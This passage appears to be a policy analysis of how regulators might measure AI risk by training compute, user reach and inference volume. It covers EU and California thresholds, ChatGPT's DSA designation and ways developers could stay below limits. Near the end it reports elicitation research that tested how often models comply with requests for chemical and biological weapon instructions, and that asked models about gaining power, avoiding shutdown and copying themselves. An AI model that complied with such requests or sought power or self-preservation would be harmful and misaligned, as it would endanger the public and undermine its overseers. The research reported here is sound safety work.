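The tenfold saving is only a rough guide. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it from a mix of compute savings and parameter reductions, and several of their examples are small language models from 2019 or systems that learned by trial and error. In the one comparison they plot, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They suggest that rules either cover every model distilled from one above the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. The first option would cover even a tiny model that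 learned a single harmless task from a large one. The second could burden small groups, such as the team of six that made the distilled model Orca.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2 per cent fall in prediction error as the smallest improvement they can reliably tell from chance. They calculate that this takes 14.4 per cent more compute, so they recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. Under this rule, a developer could train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune it with 1.4 × 10^25 and stay outside a 10^26 threshold, even though the total is 1.09 × 10^26. A small amount of fine-tuning can also greatly improve a single skill. Erben and colleagues cite a model whose score on a maths test rose from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more compute.

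In model expansion, a developer uses a small trained model as part of a larger one and then continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. The EU's cumulative count includes the compute from both stages. But expansion still saves compute overall, so the finished model may stay below a threshold that it would have crossed if the developer had trained it from scratch.

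A developer can also use less compute for training and more for each request. For mathematics and programming, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. They note that this makes every request more expensive, so it may not suit a product with many users. Someone who needs only a few answers could afford it more easily.

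### Evasion, efficiency and the search for bunching

All these techniques have ordinary commercial uses. Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they look for more efficient designs because training is expensive. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Google had good reason to want such a design whatever the law required.

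A choice is evasion if the developer would not have made it without the threshold. Stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP while the model was still improving quickly would be suspicious, and so would moving the last stage of training to a nominally separate company. Intent matters much more for deciding whether to punish a developer than for deciding which models to cover, because a dangerous model below the threshold is equally dangerous whether its developer was avoiding the rule or training efficiently.

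The published arguments about loopholes mostly concern what developers could do. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a possible scenario in which a developer trains up to the threshold and stops. Pistillo and Villalobos show that the techniques work but don't document any company using them to avoid a law. Erben and colleagues saw no evidence in 2025 that combining models to hide compute would become common. None of them reports a test for bunching like the one Ito and Sallee applied to Japanese cars, so their work doesn't show whether AI developers are bunching at the thresholds.

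Outsiders would struggle to run such a test. They have far fewer models to study than Ito and Sallee did, and their compute estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

The Commission is better placed to look for a cluster of models just under 10^25 floating-point operations. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, even for models below the stricter tier, and to provide the figure on request. Officials could collect these figures, but they would need to recalculate them all by one method, since a cluster could also result from developers choosing the lower of two honest estimates.

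### The one-third rule for modified models

The EU already has a standard for companies that modify someone else's model, with a threshold that scales with the original model's training compute. The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, but doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, the company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company has the duties of a systemic-risk provider for the modified version, including notifying the Commission.

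If a company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. The last column below adds a possible alternative, a third of the original's compute or 10^25 FLOP, whichever is lower.

| Original model's compute | Allowance under the one-third rule | Allowance if the original's compute is unknown | Allowance with a cap of 10^25 |
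|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

A company can therefore add 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without becoming its provider. A new model trained with the same amount of added compute would be at three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

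The Commission used a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion extra tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP if the model has 100 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 if it has a trillion. A fixed threshold between these figures would cover only the company modifying the larger model, although both companies made the same modification. The Commission also wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying smaller models.

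This reason justifies only part of the adjustment. If D is the amount of data in the original training and D′ the amount in the modification, the rule applies when

6ND′ > ⅓ × 6ND, or D′ > D/3

The parameters cancel out, as the Commission intended, but the result still depends on how much data the original model was trained on. Suppose two models each have 100 billion parameters, and one was trained on 10 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion. Training either of them on 5 trillion more tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule allows 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the first and 4 × 10^24 for the second. It therefore rewards growth by the test used throughout this comparison, because a company avoids the duties by starting from the more heavily trained model.

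A better argument for a fraction is that, in the formula Pistillo and Villalobos use, a third more compute lowers prediction error by about 4 per cent whatever the model's size. A fraction is therefore a reasonable way to detect a significant change in a model, but it may be less suited to controlling danger, because the same improvement could matter more in a model already close to being able to help with a serious attack.

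California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered anyone who spent at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. A modification of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted whether the original model took 2 × 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP to train, but it counts in neither case under the EU rule. The bill was weaker for smaller models, because, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, fine-tuning would apparently not have counted at all if the original model was below 10^26 FLOP.

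The cap in the table would avoid both problems. Companies that modify small models would keep an allowance in proportion to the original model, but a company that used more than 10^25 FLOP on a modification would take on duties regardless of the original's size. The drawback is that some routine updates to very large models would bring new duties, because those models need more compute per token.

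The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap around the main threshold. Suppose a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that another developer trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the company doesn't become a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer didn't do the extra training.

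Developers have a commercial reason to declare a high training compute figure for an original model, because it gives their customers more room to modify the model. A customer that knows a model took 10^26 FLOP to train has ten times the modification allowance of one that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it.

The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that it may change its approach. The rule matters more as companies use more compute to modify models, but it will never be a good measure of some of the dangers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that fine-tuning can remove safety controls built into a model. This may take only a tiny fraction of the original compute.

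### How well compute indicates risk

The main dispute about compute thresholds dates from 2024, before the EU's duties applied to any developer. Heim and Koessler defended training compute as the best available first filter. Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable for compute to serve as that filter.

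Cohere's policy paper, which draws on Hooker's, compares compute thresholds with the birth-weight thresholds doctors use to identify babies at risk. There is good evidence that birth weight is directly linked to the harm, but Cohere considers the link between compute and harm weak at two points. Better data and methods can make a model more capable without more compute, and how dangerous a capable model is depends on its safety training and how people use it. Both points are sound, although Cohere sells AI models and so has an interest in lighter regulation.

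A well-known example used against compute thresholds is that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameter counts, and a small model can make up much of the difference in compute by training on more text. Cohere's complaint that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds is also out of date, since later counts include models above 10^25 FLOP.

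Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only to decide which models to examine, so their case did not require a close link between compute and risk. A test of the finished model would be more informative, but it would come too late to give regulators advance notice of a large model.

Erben, Heim and colleagues, who wrote the JRC study, replied to Hooker in 2025. They accept that better methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, and that this improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. They argue that the threshold does not have to identify every dangerous model, because the EU can designate those that fall below it.

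They also cite evidence that compute predicts a model's average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. This supports using compute to find the models that are most capable overall. The unreliability on single tasks is a serious limitation for a regulator worried about one ability, such as designing a pathogen, because two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in that ability.

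Work from 2026 has moved further towards Hooker's view of the link without abandoning thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the compute for a model's main training run as an example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have become more important. Ansari goes further and rejects the claim that training compute determines capability in the most advanced models, but still recommends compute thresholds for initial screening, which is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed.

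Hooker was therefore largely right about the link between compute and risk, and Heim and Koessler were largely right about the use of compute as a measure. The remaining disagreement matters most under a law such as California's, which has no second way to cover a model and so misses any risky model that falls below its compute threshold.

An unreliable link between training compute and ability would do more damage in a rule that raised the limit on harm in proportion to compute than in a threshold. A threshold that misclassifies a model leads to unnecessary paperwork or a missed inspection. If a law allowed ten incidents for every 10^25 FLOP of training, a developer that used twice as much compute to reach the same ability would be allowed twice as many incidents.

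## Reach as a measure

A model's training compute is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. For some kinds of harm, the number of users matters more than how the developer trained the model.

### Which harms depend on the number of users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines risks that exist only when many people use the same model. It focuses mostly on bias. A chatbot might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, favour American cultural norms or give misleading answers about climate change. One such answer does little harm, but the effects add up. If a chatbot's slant changes the vote of one user in a thousand, it changes ten votes among 10,000 users and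 50,000 votes among 50 million, all in the same direction. The model doesn't have to be especially capable to have this effect.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot harms each person separately, so a service with ten times as many vulnerable users will probably harm about ten times as many people.

A model can help with weapons or cyberattacks without having many users, because a single person may be able to do the harm if the model is capable enough. A larger user base may include more would-be attackers, but attackers can choose which model to use. A small user base therefore gives little protection if anyone can sign up.

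Röttger and colleagues think reach alone, unlike dangerous capabilities, could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. They also think harms from reach are almost certainly happening already, since ordinary use is enough to cause them. That is plausible, but their examples are hypothetical and they don't measure how much any chatbot has changed people's opinions.

### The reach criteria in the AI Act

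Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it decides whether to put a model in the stricter tier without relying on the compute presumption. Two concern reach. The first is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

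The presumption about business users has a weaker effect than the one about compute, because a model with 10,000 business users meets only one of several criteria and the Commission still has to make a decision. The weaker effect is sensible, because 10,000 is fewer than one in a thousand EU businesses. The figure is also crude, since a sole trader and a bank with millions of customers each count as one business user.

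It is unclear whether reach alone would be enough to place a model in the systemic-risk tier. Because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, the developer of a popular but mediocre model could argue that the model falls outside the tier. However, Annex XIII refers to models with capabilities "or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the Commission can legally consider reach alongside other criteria.

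The duties in the stricter tier would only partly address these harms. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, does not change its political slant. Developers could include bias in their risk assessments, but the draft code of practice that Röttger and colleagues examined focused on four risks that all come from advanced capabilities. It treated risks to democracy and from discrimination as secondary matters for developers to consider.

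### How the Joint Research Centre study would count users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an AI-written article, scrolls through an AI-selected feed or has an AI spam filter. Without this restriction, almost every internet user would count as a user of every major model. But the restriction also excludes some of the influence that worries the researchers. If one editor uses a biased model to write articles for ten million readers, only the editor counts towards the model's reach.

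The study proposes counting registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a period, such as a month. N should be greater than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. For people without accounts, it proposes counting IP addresses.

Many companies use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests automatically. For these companies, the study would count customer accounts that send more than N requests.

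Every organization that makes a model available to users would report these figures monthly, including cloud companies that host other developers' models. The regulator would then add up the totals for each model. A hypothetical model might have these users in one month:

| Reporting organization | Users reported |
|---|---|
| Developer, through its own chatbot | 6,000,000 |
| Cloud company, through its API | 20,000 |
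| Maker of a tutoring app that uses the API | 1,500,000 |
| Large employer, through an internal tool | 30,000 |
| Total | 7,550,000 |

The regulator would have to set two thresholds. The first determines which organizations must report, based on their total users across all general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require reports from hundreds of organizations. They prefer counting users to a test based on revenue or staff, because a small company can have many users. The second threshold is the number of users at which a model's reach begins to count towards systemic risk, probably in the millions. Nobody has the data to set either threshold well, so they suggest starting the reports several months before any duties depend on them.

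They acknowledge several drawbacks:

| Drawback | Their response |
|---|---|
| One API account may serve thousands of people | The company that runs the app reports its own users |
| One person may use several IP addresses | Accept a slightly less accurate count |
| The total may count the same person more than once | The effect is probably negligible |
| The count omits people who run a model privately | There are probably too few of them to matter |
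| More companies would have duties, which could distract from the most capable models | Leave the decision to policymakers |
| Some governments regard bias as a political question | Leave the decision to policymakers |
| The regulator would need expertise in two kinds of risk | Leave the decision to policymakers |

Their answer on double counting is too optimistic. In the example above, if everyone who used the tutoring app also used the developer's chatbot, the total would be about 25 per cent too high.

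They also leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. But they have good reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Downloads, web searches and press coverage indicate popularity, not how many people use a model in a given month. Surveys fail because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model and version they are using.

Röttger and colleagues suggest adjusting the second threshold to cover only the most widely used models. If the threshold rose with the largest user counts, the growth of one popular model could release others from their duties, which is also the fault of a compute threshold tied to the largest training run. A fixed number of users would avoid this.

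### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU has already applied a user threshold to an AI service, under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its threshold of 45 million monthly EU users applies to search engines as well as platforms, and the strictest duties follow once the Commission designates a service. OpenAI has to publish the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search feature every six months:

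| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. By October 2025 the reported number was well above the threshold, and the Commission told reporters it had begun an assessment, according to Euronews (2025). The legal question was whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the law should look at what the service does.

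The Commission agreed and designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, based on the 159.1 million users OpenAI had declared. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT qualifies because it is a "hybrid service", which responds to users' questions partly by searching the web.

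OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also commission independent audits, publish a database of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its global turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

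These duties address harms from reach more directly than the AI Act's stricter tier does, but they take effect late. ChatGPT search's compliance deadline falls fifteen months after the end of the first period in which it exceeded the threshold. Unlike training compute, a service's reach is unknown until people are using it. The shopping platform Temu entered the EU in April 2023 and reported about 93.7 million monthly users by October 2024, according to the European Commission's *application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025).

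Leaving the tier is also slow. The European Commission revokes a designation only after a service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year, so one low count doesn't end a company's duties.

### A share of the population and a rate per user

The DSA's threshold represents a tenth of the EU's population. If U is the number of users and P the population, the strict duties apply when

U / P ≥ 0.1

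Users are the numerator of this ratio, so growth brings a company closer to the duties, whereas in a rate standard they are the denominator and growth makes compliance easier. A company can increase U but cannot control P. In practice the DSA's threshold hardly moves, because the Commission adjusts it only if the population changes by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level, or about 22 million people. By October 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million. The Commission reviewed the threshold that November and kept it.

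A share of the population is a reasonable measure for harms such as political bias, since an election depends on the share of voters who change their minds. But the EU's population may be the wrong one to use. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so a chatbot that every Estonian used would reach only 3 per cent of the threshold.

Other laws use lower figures. The decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a foreign AI company to appoint a domestic representative if it averages at least a million daily users in the country or meets a revenue test. California's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users and requires their developers to provide a tool for detecting AI-made content. The Korean threshold is much harder to reach than the Californian one because it counts daily users. A service that 30 million people each used once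 a month would average only about a million users a day.

### Ways to keep a user count low

Turning customers away costs a company money, so few companies are likely to stay small just to avoid a user threshold. ChatGPT search was just below the EU's threshold in March 2025, and its reported use nearly tripled in the next six months. Changing how it counts users is a cheaper way for a company to stay below the threshold.

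The easiest way to lower a user count is to define the regulated service narrowly. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million users covers only people who use ChatGPT's search feature, "only a slice" of its EU user base. Commentators disagree about what ChatGPT's DSA designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as applying to information retrieval but not to the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the decision doesn't seem to separate the two. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess anyway.

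The Commission has faced similar questions before. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), it designated WhatsApp because its broadcasting feature, Channels, had 51.7 million users. The fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, challenged its designation and lost in September 2025.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, would treat ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, partly because people can build their own versions of it, called custom GPTs, for others to use. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use those. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries. A company could therefore reduce its count by making its chatbot search less often. The chance that a person's queries trigger at least one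 search in a month, assuming that each query is independent, would change as follows:

| Share of queries that trigger a search | 3 queries a month | 20 queries a month |
|---|---|---|
| 46 per cent | 84 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 14 per cent | 64 per cent |

Even a drastic cut in searching would leave most regular users in the count, but it would remove most occasional ones. The regulator could prevent this by counting all of the service's users if the law covers any of its features.

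Counting users separately for each model, as in the Joint Research Centre study, gives developers another way to stay below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 million users and a developer has 24 million. If it assigns a third of them permanently to each of three versions of its model, each version has only 8 million users. Sending each request to a random version would not work, because regular users would then count towards all three. A regulator can prevent this avoidance by adding related versions together and counting each person once. The DSA avoids the problem because it counts the users of a service, whichever model runs it.

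User counts can also miss people who use a model through apps built on its API. The study proposes that each app report its own users, but small apps would be exempt. If 4,000 apps each had 4,000 users and the reporting threshold was 5,000, the model would reach 16 million people through those apps, but the official count would include only the 4,000 API accounts.

People without accounts are harder to count. A family or an office may share one IP address, and one person may use several. A virtual private network, which routes a person's traffic through another location, can make a European user appear to be elsewhere. Because the rule counts only people who send more than N requests, a developer could keep people without accounts out of the count by limiting each of them to N requests a month. Under Annex XIII, only registered end-users count, so a developer could lower the number counted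 by not asking people to register.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a copy. Under the study's proposal, companies that offer such copies to others would have to report their users, but people who run a model only for themselves would not count. Leaving them out is reasonable while the largest models need expensive hardware. It would matter more if phone makers built small models into their devices, since millions of people could then use a model without contacting a company's server. Modified copies also complicate the count, because a regulator that treats each as a new model will divide the users among them. Open-weight developers also can't see or limit how many people use copies that others host, even though those users could help move a developer's model into the stricter tier.

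The Commission relies on companies' own user numbers for designations, but it used other companies' data to estimate user numbers when setting the annual fees that designated companies pay for their supervision. Meta and TikTok challenged this method. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had adopted the method through the wrong kind of legal act (Court of Justice of the European Union, *the General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee*, 2025). Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that in February 2026 the Commission gave lower priority to establishing a common method for counting users.

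One advantage of reach over training compute is that online platforms and search engines must publish their EU user numbers, so researchers could test for bunching just under 45 million. They couldn't use the list of designated services for this, because it includes only those that have reached the threshold. The gaming platform Roblox is close to the threshold with 46.6 million users, and the pornography site XNXX reports exactly 45 million.

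### The size incentive under three rules

Suppose a developer called Elm has a chatbot with 40 million monthly users in the EU and receives 2,000 justified complaints of harm a month. Elm then adds a recipe assistant that attracts 15 million new users and harms nobody.

| Rule | Before, with 40 million users | After, with 55 million users | Effect of growth on the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict duties from 45 million users | No strict duties | Strict duties | Rises |
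| One outside safety test for every full 10 million users | 4 tests | 5 tests | Rises |
| At most 40 complaints per million users | Must prevent 400 complaints | Complies, with room for 200 more | Falls |

Only the limit on complaints per user rewards growth. The testing rule penalizes Elm for harmless growth, though an extra test would also let the regulator confirm that the new feature is harmless.

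The DSA's supervisory fee is a burden that grows with reach, because the Commission bases it on each service's average monthly users, but it is too small to discourage much growth. The supervision funded by the fees cost about €42.6 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2026), or about €1.8 million for each of the 24 services designated at the end of that year. The law also caps a company's fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual net income. A company that makes a loss can therefore avoid the fee however many users it has, and once a profitable company reaches the cap, its fee rises only if its profits do.

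A developer could also meet a limit on complaints per user by making its complaint form harder to find. An average over all users hides harm to a small group. If most of Elm's 2,000 complaints concern people who have become dependent on the chatbot, 15 million people looking up recipes will lower the number of complaints per user without reducing the harm to those who are dependent.

Like any rate standard, a limit per user also doesn't account for the total. Under such a limit, ten changed votes and 50,000 would be equally acceptable for the chatbot that changed one vote in a thousand.

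## Inference volume as a measure

A small group of users can account for heavy use. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had roughly 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models on its human-feedback platforms, or about 2,660 each, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors were far too few to reach the million monthly users at which California's AI Transparency Act applies, but they used the models about as much as 4 million people asking 33 questions each.

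Total inference is the number of tasks multiplied by the inference spent on each task. More inference per task can make a model more capable, while more tasks give it more chances to fail. The total can't separate these effects. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a company spends 100 times as much inference on each task, its chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. The total is then unchanged, although the model may be more capable and has fewer chances to fail.

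Ord also gives a rough formula for all the compute a model uses in its lifetime:

C ≈ ND + C_post + dNI

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, C_post the compute for later stages of training, d the number of requests and I the number of tokens per answer. The formula leaves out constant factors, which are about six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token in deployment. A model with 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens that gives 1,000-token answers would use as much compute to answer 30 billion requests as it used in its main training run. At a billion requests a day, that takes a month.

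### More inference per task

A model can use extra inference to reason at length before it answers, or to make several attempts and pick the best. OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind, scored higher on a difficult mathematics test the more compute it used per question. Ord reports that its successor, o3, used 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini without reaching a plateau. By 2026 the amount of reasoning had become an ordinary product setting. According to Ansari, Google offers four levels for Gemini 3.

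Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing such a model with one that relies on training alone:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference, or four orders of magnitude more, the index is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The index puts it above both the EU and American thresholds, although its training compute is below both.

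The result is very sensitive to the weight of 0.7, which Ord bases on two earlier studies, one of them about board games. The studies suggest that a tenfold increase in inference is often equivalent to 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more training.

| Weight on inference | Index | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 10^26 FLOP |
| 0.7 | 26.8 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 28 | 10^28 FLOP |

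The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 100. The savings that Pistillo and Villalobos estimated for training compute imply weights in the same range. But Villalobos also co-wrote one of the studies Ord used, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A regulator would need to base its weights on experiments with the tasks it worries about. According to Ord, extra inference helps most when a model can check its answers objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, or when a task takes people a long time. A weight measured on mathematics problems could overstate how much extra inference helps on a task where the model can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

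The weight also varies with the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) presents a mathematical model of reasoning in which the best way to use inference depends on both the task's difficulty and the AI model's ability. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, so a model as capable as GPT-4 might gain nothing from most of a 100,000-fold increase. A constant weight ignores this limit and implies that a model trained with 10^20 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27 if it had ten billion times the inference.

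The index also needs a baseline, since "10,000 times the usual inference" has no meaning until someone defines the usual amount. It also matters whether the regulator measures the average request or the most demanding one. A company might use the normal amount of inference for ordinary questions and 100,000 times as much for one scientific problem. The average would barely change, but the system would be much more capable on that problem. The highest amount available is therefore a better measure of capability than the average.

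Ord offers the formula as a way to estimate capability, but he sees serious problems with adding inference to legal thresholds. Training compute is a fixed property of a model, while inference depends on how someone uses it, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. He suggests keeping a 10^26 threshold for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Developers now train most leading models this way, so the lower threshold would apply to them.

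A threshold on the index would not reward growth, since extra inference could only bring a model closer to the point where duties apply. But a limit on harm that loosened as the index rose would be easy to exploit, because a developer could turn up a setting to raise its allowance.

### More tasks and the chance of failure

If a model has probability p of failing on each query, the probability of at least one failure in n queries is

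1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single query goes well, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all do. Suppose the model fails seriously once in 100 million queries on average:

| Queries | Probability of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 per cent | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 63 per cent | 1 |
| 1 billion | 99.995 per cent | 10 |
| 10 billion | Practically 100 per cent | 100 |

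Once at least one failure is almost certain, additional queries hardly change that probability, but the expected number of failures, np, keeps rising. The expected number is therefore more useful for a service with billions of queries.

The formula assumes that every query is equally risky and that failures are independent. In practice, failures may cluster, since a flaw that one question exposes will probably appear when other people ask similar questions. Clustering changes the probability of at least one failure but not the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the probabilities for the individual queries.

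Ordinary testing reveals little about failures this rare. If a developer runs m random test queries and sees no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/m. A million tests without a failure are consistent with a rate of about 3 in a million, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a billion queries.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict these failures from tests too small to contain them. They measured how often a model would fail if someone sent it the same query repeatedly, rather than only whether it failed once, and called this the elicitation probability. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one test may still comply once in 10,000 attempts.

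Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method studies how the highest values grow as the number of queries rises. It converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

For many kinds of data, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

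Suppose the elicitation probability exceeded by 1 query in 100 is 10^-6, and the one exceeded by 1 in 1,000 is 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 per cent | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01 per cent | Measured |
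| 10,000 | 0.2 per cent | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7 per cent | Forecast |

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores without giving extra weight to the extremes. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

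| What they forecast | Average error of their method | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Probability of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Yet 72 per cent of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method underestimated the probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

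The probability of at least one failure could be high even when no single query was likely to cause one. To calculate it, the researchers used a version of the formula above that gives each query its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it is free to act.

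In most of the misuse tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating answers. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords that suggested useful instructions. They correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time that at least one query would succeed more often than not.

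These tests covered increases in volume of up to about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that people will ask the same mixture of questions after release as in the test, but attackers adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. On toxic prompts from real users, the method underestimated the probability of a response starting with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. The paper also proves that such errors can occur whenever real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

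Researchers have also trained models to fail more predictably. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without raising the worst-case risk. If the approach works for commercial models, a regulator could ask for models whose failures are both less common and easier to forecast.

Measuring rare failures on a known query is already becoming easier. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, where failures are common, and then corrects for how much less likely the real model is to give each answer. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. The method doesn't show which queries people will send.

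### How the permitted rate must change with volume

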